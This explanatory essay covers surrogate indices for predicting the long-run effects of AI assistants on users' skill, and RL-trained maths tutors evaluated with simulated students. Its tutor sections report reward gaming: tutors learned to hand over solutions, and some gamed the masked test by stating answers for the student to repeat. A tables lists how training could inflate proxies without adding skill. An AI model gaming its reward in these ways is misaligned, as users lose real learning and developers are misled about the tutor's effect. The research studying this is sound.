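Outside tests such as school exams are useful because people have a reason to do well on them and usually can't use the assistant. Stanford University has announced that OpenAI will share data from school classrooms with its researchers to study how AI use affects students. This kind of research intrudes most on privacy because it requires connecting people's chats with their results, and many of these people are children. Removing names helps only partly, because researchers still need some identifier to follow the same person over time. For example, OpenAI tied survey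 answers and conversations to internal user identifiers in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

In the study by Cheng and colleagues, users chose to donate their chat histories and received a report on them in return. After reading it, 19 of the 52 donors said they intended to ask AI for fewer judgments and decisions. That may be good for them, but it means participants in such a study may stop behaving like other users.

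To improve a training reward, a developer could regularly test the unaided skill of a panel of consenting users rather than every user. It could then check whether anything measurable in an ordinary conversation predicts what people can later do alone.

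## Predicting long-run effects from short-run measurements

A developer can test a panel of users at the end of a conversation and again three months later, and work out how the two results are related. The developer could then use the first test alone to predict the later result, and judge each new version of an assistant without waiting three months. Doctors and economists have used such shortcuts for decades, so there is a good deal of theory about when they fail.

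### The surrogate index

A surrogate index combines several proxies, or short-run measurements, into one prediction of a long-run outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, define it as

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s,\, X=x]$$

where $Y$ is the long-run outcome, $S$ the proxies, and $X$ whatever the researchers knew about the person beforehand. They estimate $\mu$ from older records that contain both the proxies and the outcome. In a new randomised experiment, where the outcome still lies in the future, they calculate the index for each participant and compare the averages:

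$$\hat\tau = \overline{\mu(S,X)}_{\text{new}} - \overline{\mu(S,X)}_{\text{old}}$$

As an invented example, suppose a developer's records show that each extra point on an unaided test at the end of a session is associated with 0.4 points more skill three months later. Each extra percentage point in the share of later problems that the user first tries alone is associated with another 0.3 points. If a new assistant raises the test score by 10 points but lowers the share by 20 percentage points, the index predicts a change in skill of $0.4 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = -2$ points. A developer could use such an index to estimate the terminal value of a conversation.

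The prediction is correct on average under three assumptions. First, the treatment must be unconfounded, meaning that nothing that affects people's skill also influences which assistant they get, apart from characteristics the researchers account for. Random assignment ensures this. Second, the proxies must fully mediate the effect, so that two similar people with the same proxy values have the same expected skill later, whichever assistant they used. This assumption, called surrogacy, fails if the assistant changes a habit that the proxies don't capture. Third, the relation between proxies and outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the old records, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. They prove that researchers cannot jointly test these assumptions with the data used to calculate the index. Doing so requires data on people whose treatment and long-run outcome are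 both known.

Athey and colleagues had such data from a Californian job programme for welfare recipients. They set aside the later outcomes from one site, Riverside, and built an index from 13,725 people at three others. The programme raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. An index based on the first six quarters gave an estimate of 6.1 points, although the average effect during those quarters was 11.7 points. An index based on the first quarter alone gave an estimate of only 1.1 points.

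The estimate depends heavily on full mediation. Without that assumption, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. When Athey and colleagues checked against the later outcomes, full mediation clearly failed with three or fewer quarters of proxies, but they found no sign of failure with six. Comparability did fail, but by little enough that the estimate was still accurate. Nobody could have known this in advance, and it is still unknown how long one would have to observe an assistant's users.

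### The surrogate paradox

Doctors once used a drug to suppress irregular heartbeats because patients with more of them were more likely to die of heart disease. The drug suppressed them, but follow-up trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death. Chen, Geng and Jia named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). It occurs when a treatment improves a proxy that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

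The same thing could happen with an assistant. Suppose that students who practise alone get an exam score of 40 plus half their practice score, so a practice score of 60 leads to an exam score of 70. An assistant raises the average practice score to 80, and an index built from the earlier students predicts an exam score of 80. But because the assistant did part of the work, the students score 15 points less than predicted. Their score of 65 is 5 points lower than it would have been without the assistant, although the index predicted a gain of 10.

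In this example, the harm does not pass through the proxy. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists two other causes of the paradox. One is a hidden factor that affects both the proxy and the outcome. For example, curious people may ask an assistant more questions and also learn more. If a new assistant ends every reply by inviting another question, it will get more questions without making anyone more curious. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a hidden factor can produce the paradox even when the proxies carry the treatment's entire effect, so adding more proxies does not necessarily prevent it.

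The paradox can also arise when the treatment improves the proxy for some people but the outcome depends on the proxy for others. Suppose an assistant raises practice scores by 10 points for the stronger half of a class, who would get full marks on the exam anyway. It lowers the weaker half's practice scores by 4 points, which lowers their exam scores by 4 points too. The average practice score rises by 3 points, while the average exam score falls by 2.

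### What online platforms have found

Online platforms often face this problem because they run thousands of short experiments but care about users' behaviour months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, which is the short-run effect on the same metric. For example, to predict a change in daily visitors six months from now, one would look at the change in daily visitors this week.

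The best-documented support comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) re-examined 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test groups in all. They predicted each two-month result from the first two weeks of the same metric. The predictions led to the same launch decision as the actual two-month results about 95% of the time.

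That figure is less impressive than it looks because most changes made no detectable difference. Of the changes a developer would have launched using the two-week index, 79% also qualified after two months, and these made up 65% of all the changes that qualified then. Together, these numbers imply that only about one change in ten qualified, so never launching anything would have matched the two-month decisions about 90% of the time. The two-month outcome was also a 63-day average that included the 14 days used to predict it. Still, using the index would never have led a developer to launch a change that turned out to be significantly harmful, which is the mistake they would most want to avoid.

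The workshop paper also collects cases where the sign did change:

- Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse. People put more effort into rephrasing their searches, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.
- Facebook cut notifications to the most relevant ones. Time spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.
- YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen.

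Another Facebook experiment removed some quality terms from the ranking formula, mainly those that demoted clickbait and pages built to show adverts. The affected users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active after two years (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*).

It is hard to say how rare such reversals are. Workshop participants thought published accounts exaggerate how common they are because reversals make better stories. But companies usually stop an experiment early when it goes badly, so they have little data on the long-run effects of harmful changes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence.

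### Why skill is a harder case

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may pose a similar prediction problem. The platforms' experience is probably a good guide to how many people will still use an assistant in six months, but it is a much worse guide to users' skill.

The platforms can use a metric's own short-run value because they already record it. For skill, the equivalent would be what a user can do alone after the first session, which an ordinary conversation doesn't measure. The conversation does show how well the user performs with help, but that can move in the opposite direction from skill, as it did in the chess experiment and probably with GPT Base in the Turkish classrooms. A developer who followed the platforms' advice and used the nearest available number could therefore get the sign of even the short-run effect on skill wrong.

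It is also unclear whether higher values on the usual engagement measures are good or bad. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how to choose a recommendation system's rewards so that they predict whether people will keep using it. Users came back sooner after longer sessions, with a median difference in return time of about 2.7 hours between sessions above and below 20 minutes. The paper counts a quick return as a success, but someone who comes back to an assistant two hours later with the same kind of spreadsheet problem may not have learned how to solve it.

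The cases where platforms saw reversals also resemble the choice between answering and coaching. Most involved the quality of what people saw, where a change reduces activity at first but brings benefits later. Coaching likewise takes more of the user's time at first. Job programmes show how a short-run measure can undervalue changes like these. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 207 studies and found that programmes focused on finding a job quickly had similar effects in the short and long run, while training programmes had larger effects after the first year. Judging all the programmes by first-year employment would therefore have undervalued training.

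Another difficulty is that people keep using a new assistant after researchers have recorded the proxies, so measurements from the first session can't capture what happens in the fiftieth. Sigerson and colleagues note that any permanent change to a service therefore violates the assumption that the proxies fully mediate its long-run effect. Platforms often get usable predictions anyway, perhaps because many effects on engagement stabilize quickly. Effects on skill and reliance may not stabilize quickly if the two reinforce each other, as they do in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

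### Candidate proxies for competence

The most direct proxy for long-run skill is a problem the user solves alone at the end of the session. There is some evidence that this test predicts which group will do better later. In the cover-letter and essay experiments, the group that was ahead on the immediate test was still ahead a day or a week later. These delays are too short to show how well such a test predicts skill months later.

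Older experiments show that a test at the end of a session can miss differences in learning. In a 1929 study that Soderstrom and Bjork review, two groups learned lists of words until they could recall every word. One group then stopped, while the other went through the lists as many times again. Both groups would have scored full marks on a test at the moment of mastery, but the group that continued remembered more on tests up to 28 days later. Tiredness can also hide learning. In a 1969 experiment, people who practised climbing a ladder with little rest did worse during training than people who rested more, but they had caught up on a later test. Scoring an assistant on an end-of-session problem could therefore penalise it for making its users work hard.

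A transfer test uses a new problem that needs the method the user has just practised. This makes it harder to succeed by remembering an answer, as people could with the repeated problem in Liu and colleagues' fraction test. But transfer problems are harder to write, particularly for open-ended work. After help with a cover letter, the natural test is to write another, which few people would agree to do. And if a problem is too hard, everyone fails it and the developer learns nothing. Where developers can write good transfer problems, these are probably the best single proxy for long-run skill, since most people want to be able to solve problems they haven't seen before.

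The user's share of the reasoning is much easier to measure, because a language model can estimate it from the transcript. The evidence that it predicts long-run skill is weak. In the logic-puzzle experiment that randomised the price of help, the link between working alone and improvement was fragile, and the people who practised cover letters with AI wrote less but learned more. A larger share may also just mean that the user already knew the method.

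Persistence, or how long someone tries before giving up, is an attractive short-run measure because it is closer to the habit of delegating than a test score is. But the evidence that AI assistance reduces it comes mostly from Liu and colleagues' reading experiment. Persistence also isn't always sensible, since someone who struggles for an hour with a problem beyond their ability may learn nothing. Researchers could measure the habit more directly by giving the assistant back after the unaided problem and recording whether the user attempts the next one before asking for help.

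An index of competence should probably give most of its weight to a transfer problem and this last choice, and little to the transcript. Combining measurements helps if each one covers something the others miss. Athey and colleagues argue that using several tests also reduces the problem of "teaching to the test", in which a treatment raises the score on one exam without producing the benefits that usually come with a higher score.

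### From evaluating assistants to training them

If such an index predicted long-run skill well for a dozen existing assistants, it would be reasonable to use it to choose between two new versions that were not built to score well on it. Using it as a training reward would be much riskier, because training would reinforce any behaviour that raises the index, whether or not it improves long-run skill.

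For example, suppose the twelve existing assistants raised scores on the final problem only by teaching, and each point on that problem went with 0.8 points of later skill, so the index was right about all of them. During training, the model tries many behaviours. Good teaching raises the score by 10 points and later skill by 8. Guessing the final problem and drilling the user on it for the last two minutes raises the score by 20 points and later skill by 1. The index predicts that later skill will rise by 8 points with teaching and 16 with drilling, so training favours drilling.

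The platforms know this problem as metric gaming. One workshop participant described a class of past experiments in which engagement after seven days predicts engagement after 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it raises the first number without the change in users that used to raise the second. Each of the proxies for competence has a similar weakness:

| Proxy | How training could raise it without adding skill |
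|---|---|
| Unaided problem at the end | Drill the likely problem just before the test |
| Transfer problem | Rehearse the family of problems from which the test comes |
| User's share of the reasoning | Withhold help, or have the user repeat the assistant's reasoning |
| Persistence | Break the work into steps so easy that nobody gives up |

Choosing the best of many candidates causes errors even without such tricks, because a high predicted effect is partly luck. If true effects and prediction errors are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, the expected true effect of any candidate is half what the index predicts. This matters little when a developer compares two assistants, but training involves a very large number of comparisons and moves towards the highest scores, where the errors are largest.

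Optimising an index can still work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a firm that used one to decide which customers to target. This did better than the firm's existing policy, whereas directly optimising revenue from the first one to six months gave no detectable improvement. The index-based policy also performed similarly to one learned from actual revenue over 18 months, although Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little statistical power. But a language model has more ways to exploit an index than a firm deciding who gets an offer, because it can vary every sentence it writes.

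A developer could make exploitation harder by drawing the final problems from a large bank that the assistant never sees, and by keeping one kind of test out of the reward. If scores on the rewarded tests rise while scores on the withheld test stay flat, the assistant has probably learned a shortcut. This comparison takes minutes per user, but it can't detect a shortcut whose gains appear on both tests but fade within a week. To detect that kind, the developer has to test the newly trained assistant's users later.

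### Simulated users add another prediction

During training, a simulated user would usually solve the final problem in place of a real person. Developers would then have to predict a real person's score from the simulated user's score, and use that prediction to estimate what the person can do months later.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out what the first of these predictions requires. They use a language model's response as a proxy for a human one, which depends on a version of the surrogate index's assumptions. The model's response must capture everything about the treatment that affects the human response, and the relation between the two must be the same in the new experiment as in the data used to learn it. In a public archive of tests by the website Upworthy, they found that language models' raw responses recovered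 only 39% of the effect on people. Using human data to learn how the two kinds of response were related closed the gap.

Training can rank behaviours wrongly if simulated users misstate some effects by a larger proportion than others, and we have no reason to expect the proportion to be the same for every effect. Suppose clear explanations raise a simulated student's score by 10 points and practice raises it by 8, while real people gain 4 points from explanations and 7 from practice. Training would then favour explanations, although practice works better. Averaging many simulated conversations removes random noise but does not correct this error.

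Persson and colleagues propose a check that uses human results from past treatments. Failing it shows that the simulated responses miss part of the effect, but passing it doesn't establish that they will capture the effect of a new treatment, and training is meant to find new ways of helping. They add that long-term outcomes make the problem harder. Predicting skill three months later requires a simulated student that learns as people do during the session and an index that accurately predicts what real people retain.

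### Long experiments that could validate an index

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate index requires some long experiments. A few can show that an index is badly wrong. Researchers need many to show that it is reliable, because they have to see whether changes that raise the index also tend to raise the long-run outcome.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe a way to express the remaining risk. If the effects in past experiments follow a normal distribution, the probability that a treatment harms the outcome despite an effect of $s$ on the proxy is

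$$P(\Delta_Y < 0 \mid \Delta_S = s) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\beta_Y + b\,(s-\beta_S)}{\omega}\right)$$

Here $\beta_S$ and $\beta_Y$ are the average effects on the proxy and the outcome, $b$ is how much the effect on the outcome rises with the effect on the proxy, $\omega$ is the spread in the effect on the outcome that the proxy leaves unexplained, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose, for illustration, that past assistants raised the final test score by 4 points on average and later skill by 2, with $b = 0.45$ and $\omega = 2.4$. If the effects on the proxy have a standard deviation of 4, the two effects have a correlation of 0.6. A new assistant that raises the test score by 4 points would still have a 20% chance of reducing later skill, compared with 2.5% for one that raises it by 10 points.

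This calculation becomes less reliable the more future assistants differ from past ones. The experiments should therefore randomise people between assistants that help in different ways, including some that score well in conversation but may leave people less able. They need to run long enough to detect this harm, so participants would have to know about the risk and be free to leave. Some of the assistants should have been trained on the index itself, because the index is most likely to fail for those assistants. Participants should keep the same assistant throughout and take an unaided test after several months, even if they have stopped using it.

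This analysis can show a link between short-run and long-run effects even if no assistant has any effect. If one group in an experiment happens to contain more able people, it will do better on both the first test and the later one. Across many experiments, these chance differences make the two measured effects correlate. One remedy that Sigerson and colleagues describe is to split each experiment's participants at random, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and on the outcome in the other.

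The number of experiments needed depends on the index. Learning the weights from experiments alone requires at least as many experiments as there are proxies, and in practice many more. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used 196 long experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. Their data violated both full mediation and comparability, so they predicted each new experiment's effect on day 55 directly from its effects during the first 20 days, using the past experiments whose effects had developed most similarly. This method doesn't assume that the proxies capture everything, but it does require similar past experiments.

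An assistant's developer could start with fewer experiments. If scores on the delayed test have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 3-point difference between two assistants with 80% power takes about 1,100 people per group. Twenty such experiments would need about 44,000 people to take the delayed test. That is feasible for a company with many millions of users, but it is far more people than in any of the skill experiments described so far.

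A validated index may not stay valid for long. Sigerson and colleagues warn that even an index for notifications can become outdated as the notifications change, and assistants change faster. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies. For assistants, the indices would also need to have worked for more than one generation of models, because developers save no time if they must validate an index again for every release.

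## Tutors trained on what a simulated student can do alone

Several research groups have already trained language models as maths tutors by testing a simulated student after each conversation. A second language model plays the student and attempts a problem, and the tutor's reward depends on the result. The score is a rough version of a terminal value, because it measures the student's state at the end of the conversation.

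A typical training run for EDUARDO, a tutor from ETH Zurich, uses about 25,600 conversations, and the student attempts the final problem 16 times after each one. The run takes 10 to 12 hours with a simulated student but would be far too slow with real students.

### TutorRL: a retest with the answer in view

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained an earlier tutor, TutorRL, from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The student was another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and they used problems that it solves alone between 1% and 60% of the time.

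After a conversation of at most 16 messages, the student answers the same problem again several times, with the whole conversation still in view. Its share of correct answers is $r_{\mathrm{sol}}$. A judge model also reads the conversation and checks whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it was helpful. If the conversation passes every check, $r_{\mathrm{ped}}$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is

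$$r = r_{\mathrm{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\mathrm{ped}})$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty that the developer chooses. The training algorithm compares eight conversations about the same problem and makes the tutor's messages in the better ones more likely. It solves credit assignment crudely, by giving every message in a conversation the same credit.

Because the student can still read the tutor's messages, the retest measures aided performance, and the easiest way to raise it is to state the answer. Suppose the student is right 95% of the time when the tutor states the answer and 60% of the time when the tutor only gives hints. With $\lambda = 0.25$, stating the answer earns a reward of 0.70 and hinting earns 0.60. With $\lambda = 0.5$, stating the answer earns only 0.45, while hinting still earns 0.60. Hinting earns more only when the penalty exceeds the gap between the two success rates,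 which differs from problem to problem.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| $\lambda = 1.0$ | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

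Training without a penalty tripled how often the tutor gave away the solution. Larger penalties mostly reduced this, though not steadily, and also lowered the student's score.

Even with the penalty, the retest doesn't measure learning. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring learning would require a delayed test of whether the student can transfer what it learned.

### EDUARDO: a new problem without the tutor's words

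*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) changed the test so that telling students the answer would no longer raise the tutor's score. The title refers to the problem that students get stuck with too little help but learn nothing with too much, because the tutor has done the work. Two of the researchers had also worked on TutorRL.

For each training problem, they had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write a variant with different numbers or a different story but the same solution method. They kept the variant only if the model reached the stated answer again when solving it from scratch. In one pair, the task is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 and of 34,034. A student who remembers that the first answer is 53 still has to work out the second, which is 50.

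Before any tutoring, the student attempts the variant 16 times, and $p_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the share it gets right. The student is again Llama 3.1 8B. It isn't told to act confused, so its mistakes are real. The tutor and the student then discuss the original problem. The tutor isn't given a solution, so it has to solve the problem itself and work out from the student's messages what is going wrong.

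When the conversation ends, the training program replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's messages as they were. The student attempts the variant another 16 times with only this record in view, which gives $p_{\mathrm{post}}$. It has lost everything the tutor wrote but kept its own notes. The gain is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{\mathrm{post}} - p_{\mathrm{pre}}}{1 - p_{\mathrm{pre}}} & \text{if } p_{\mathrm{post}} > p_{\mathrm{pre}} \\[2ex] p_{\mathrm{post}} - p_{\mathrm{pre}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

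If the student's success rate rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so $\Delta$ is 0.25. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 also gives 0.25, because the gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.40. A fall from 0.40 to 0.30 gives −0.10.

A judge model also checks that the tutor said nothing false and left no mistake uncorrected, and that it didn't give away the solution. If either check fails, the reward is −0.2, however much the student gained. The tutor fails the second check even for naming the key method before the student has tried anything, or for asking a question that already contains the key step, such as "What do you get when you factor out $x$?" A conversation that passes both checks earns $\Delta$, but a positive $\Delta$ is reduced if the tutor writes or reasons at great length.

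TutorRL had a variant with a similar all-or-nothing penalty, so the main novelty is the test. Because giving away the answer should no longer raise the student's score, Macina and colleagues could use the same penalty value for tutors of four sizes.

### Why the new test didn't stop the telling

Macina and colleagues retrained the smallest version of EDUARDO, with 4 billion parameters, leaving out one part at a time to see what each does.

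| Version | Simulated gain | Conversations that handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% |
| Without masking | 0.24 | 13% |

The 13% is unreliable because 27% of the tutor's messages in that version reached the student empty, so they couldn't give anything away. The tutor's reasoning had used up the available space.

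Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, but the simulated student gained almost as much. The 95% confidence intervals for the two gains, 0.21 to 0.29 and 0.20 to 0.27, overlap almost completely. According to Macina and colleagues, this student gains about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it. Copying may still help after masking because a student who restates the tutor's solution has put it into its own notes. During development, some tutors exploited this by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it. The rules for the first gate now forbid this.

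Macina and colleagues conclude that a learning-gain reward doesn't by itself distinguish teaching from giving the answer, because training doesn't remove a behaviour that doesn't lower the reward. They have shown this for only one simulated student, with one training run per version. Real learners sometimes learn less when they are given the answer. The chess players who could see the best move on demand improved less, so a test without help would have distinguished the two kinds of assistance. But people who practised writing cover letters with finished examples learned more than those who practised alone.

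If real maths students are like the chess players, EDUARDO's simulated student is too forgiving, and a more realistic one might make the second gate unnecessary. If they are like the letter writers, the second gate forbids something useful. Either way, much of the tutor's reluctance to tell comes from a rule its developers wrote, not something the test detected.

The simulated gain also ranks tutors poorly. Every competent tutor that Macina and colleagues tried scored between 0.19 and 0.29, including commercial models without this training. TutorRL scored 0.13 even though it gave away the solution in 83% of conversations. (That rate is far above the rates its developers reported for tutors with a substantial penalty, probably in part because the newer definition is stricter.) Much of the gain apparently comes from the student's own attempts rather than the tutoring.

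The new problem and the mask do seem to affect how the tutor teaches. A scoring model compared single replies by the tutor with what human teachers had written at the same point in a conversation. It rated the tutor's reply higher in 78% of cases for the full 4-billion-parameter EDUARDO, 65% for the version without masking, and 56% for the version without the new problem. For the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, this share rose from 82% before training to 89% after it on one set of conversations, but fell from 84% to 82% on another. These scores measure how much a reply looks like good teaching, which didn't always match what students learned in StudentBench.

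### How training removed independent work

The only teaching techniques specified in the reward are the ones the gates forbid, so changes in technique indicate what the optimisation favoured. Macina and colleagues had a language model sort the largest tutor's messages in 100 simulated tutoring situations into 13 kinds. The situations were based on transcripts of human tutors.

Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9% of the tutor's moves, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%, as expected with the gates. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, although the tutor could also have turned to analogies or smaller steps. Asking for a justification gets the student to write down their own reasoning, which is what the mask keeps.

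Requests for independent work fell to 0.0%. They are part of support fading, in which a tutor gradually reduces help until the learner works alone. Macina and colleagues attribute the drop to the short horizon. The benefits of fading appear over several problems, but an EDUARDO conversation ends after one. Within that conversation, asking another guiding question is more likely to raise the score than letting the student work alone.

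This is the most direct evidence from a trained system that a reward based on one conversation can remove behaviour that has a longer-term benefit. The explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has trained the same tutor over a series of problems to see whether the requests return.

The narrow final test may be part of the cause, along with the short horizon. It measures whether the student can solve one similar problem immediately, but not whether the student would start the next problem alone or wait for a guiding question. If the test measured that too, a tutor that gradually withdrew its help might score better, even with training still limited to one conversation.

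But this, like training over ten problems, would work only if the simulated student's tendency to ask for help depended on how the tutor had treated it. If the student never came to rely on help, training wouldn't penalize a tutor for helping every time.

Developers can also write rules that make a tutor gradually withdraw its help, instead of relying on a reward to teach it to do so. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) presents a tutor that increases and withdraws its help according to what the learner does. With such rules, developers have to decide when the tutor should withdraw help.

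### StudentSim: simulated students built from real records

Llama's mistakes are real, but people may make different ones. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained simulators on records of 60 individual learners: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 maths students. One person's records are too few to train a model from scratch, so the team first trained a model on records from many learners in the same subject, then trained a separate copy further on each person's records.

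They measured the simulator's fidelity, which is how well it reproduces what the person did on problems it hadn't seen in training, and its responsiveness, which is how often it corrects a mistake after reading a tutor's advice. In chess, StudentSim predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model given the player's history and told to imitate them. After advice, StudentSim switched to the right move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. In maths, the difference in fidelity was small (64% against 61%).

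A responsiveness score of 91% shows that the simulator is easy to teach, but it doesn't show whether the person it imitates is equally easy to teach. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the advice, and the "right" response came from a chess program or an answer key. The records don't contain what the real person did after reading that advice. A simulator that always followed good advice would get a perfect score but would imitate most students poorly.

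Yang and colleagues then trained a tutor using the version of the chess simulator trained on many players. The tutor sees a position and a bad move that a real player made, and writes some advice. The simulator reads the advice and chooses again. The reward depends on how much better the chess program Stockfish rates the new move. Two other scores multiply this reward. One reflects whether the advice follows the intended teaching style, and the other lowers the reward if the advice misdescribes the board.

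For comparison, the researchers trained the same tutor with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and kept a third copy without this training. Eight competitive players gave 74 ratings of the advice.

| Source of the tutor's reward | Free of misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim and the two extra scores | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

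The tutor trained with StudentSim did best on all three measures. But its training used two extra scores that the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 didn't have, and those scores reward almost exactly what the first and last columns measure. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from a more faithful student. Yang and colleagues reply that the extra scores require access to the simulator's internal workings, which GPT-5.4's users don't have. That is a practical advantage for StudentSim, but a developer could have combined GPT-5.4 with a separate program that checks statements about the board. The smallest gain over GPT-5.4 was in the quality of guidance, which neither extra score targets as directly.

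The reward is also closer to TutorRL's than to EDUARDO's, since the simulated player chooses again in the same position while still seeing the advice. A tutor could raise the reward by naming the best move, although this may conflict with the teaching style. The human raters only judged the advice, and nobody measured whether players who received it played better afterwards.

### Memory, forgetting and motivation

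The student models in these projects are frozen, so training changes only the tutor. Like CollabLLM's simulated user, the student carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so a tutor that made real people dependent over months would get the same reward as one that didn't.

Even within a conversation, the simulated student's memory is unlike a person's. EDUARDO's test deletes everything the tutor wrote and keeps everything the student wrote, while people forget some of both. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models. People could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memory usually made little difference. Restricting them to four short notes brought their scores closer to people's, but they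 still often forgot different things than people did.

Training a tutor on a simulated student with perfect memory gives it no incentive to repeat important points. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, people read documents and then answered questions about them. Unmodified frontier models predicted that readers would answer every question correctly, so they were useless for deciding which document taught best. The models with the most humanlike memory predicted better, though still far from perfectly.

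Some developers build simulated students that forget. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025), the simulated student has a mastery level for each concept, and that level decays when the concept goes unused for a number of steps. A tutor could then earn more reward by returning to old material. But how soon it should return depends on the decay rate, and if the designers guess that rate wrong, the tutor will learn the wrong schedule. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that how valid such simulators are depends on stating explicitly what the student knows and how it learns.

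The student may also know too much from the start. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model only instructed to play a beginner tends to drift towards expertise. The paper's approach is to remove knowledge from the model and then reteach it.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones in online maths tutoring for middle-school pupils. A model was given the conversation up to some point and wrote the pupil's next message. When the real pupil made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake only 2% of the time with one of the study's prompts, which was taken from TutorRL with few changes. It was also right too often overall. Small models trained on real conversations imitated pupils' style and behaviour better, but the best of them matched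 only 8% of the mistakes. Nobody knows the highest achievable figure, since a pupil might make a different mistake on another day.

These results apply only partly to TutorRL and EDUARDO, whose student is a much weaker model that really fails at many of the problems. But a tutor has to respond to the student's particular misunderstanding, and if Llama gets a problem wrong for different reasons than a 13-year-old would, the tutor may learn to correct misunderstandings the child doesn't have.

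Testing a tutor with other simulated students can reveal whether it has only learned one model's quirks. *PEARL* (2026) reports improvements of 11.0 to 14.9 points with each of three simulators for another tutor trained by reinforcement learning. This is evidence that the tutor did not overfit to one simulator, but it can't rule out weaknesses that all the simulators share, such as too good a memory or endless patience.

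Patience may be the hardest student trait to simulate. Real pupils can stop replying, and a tutor that asks one guiding question after another gives them more chances to do so. The frozen student in EDUARDO keeps answering and is instructed to cooperate with the teacher, so training can favour long questioning that a bored teenager would abandon. Encouragement might keep real pupils from quitting, but it remained rare, at 2.0% of the tutor's moves, because the reward gives it no credit.

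### Tests with real students

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say they haven't validated TutorRL with real students, and Macina and colleagues evaluated EDUARDO with simulated conversations, scoring models and recorded dialogues. There is very little human evidence against which to check simulated gains. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors based on language models. Ten measured whether people learned, and only one tested transfer or retention after a delay. Many of the other studies had different aims, so these counts don't show that their tutors failed.

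In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) trained a program on simulated pupils and then tested it with real ones. The program chooses among 20 sets of instructions for a tutor, depending on the subject. The simulated pupils were motivated, mediocre or unmotivated, and the reward was based on a language model's ratings of teaching quality. In simulation, the program clearly beat the instructions the tutoring company already used (0.694 against 0.647). In a randomised trial with 359 Dutch high-school pupils and 656 conversations, the advantage disappeared (0.565 against 0.569).

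Chang and colleagues gave the live program only an eighth as much simulated training as the simulated one, to avoid overfitting, and then continued training it on real conversations. Its longer conversations finished about three messages sooner without a loss in rated quality. Still, both figures are ratings of the conversation. The advantage disappeared on that measure, and neither figure shows whether pupils learned more.

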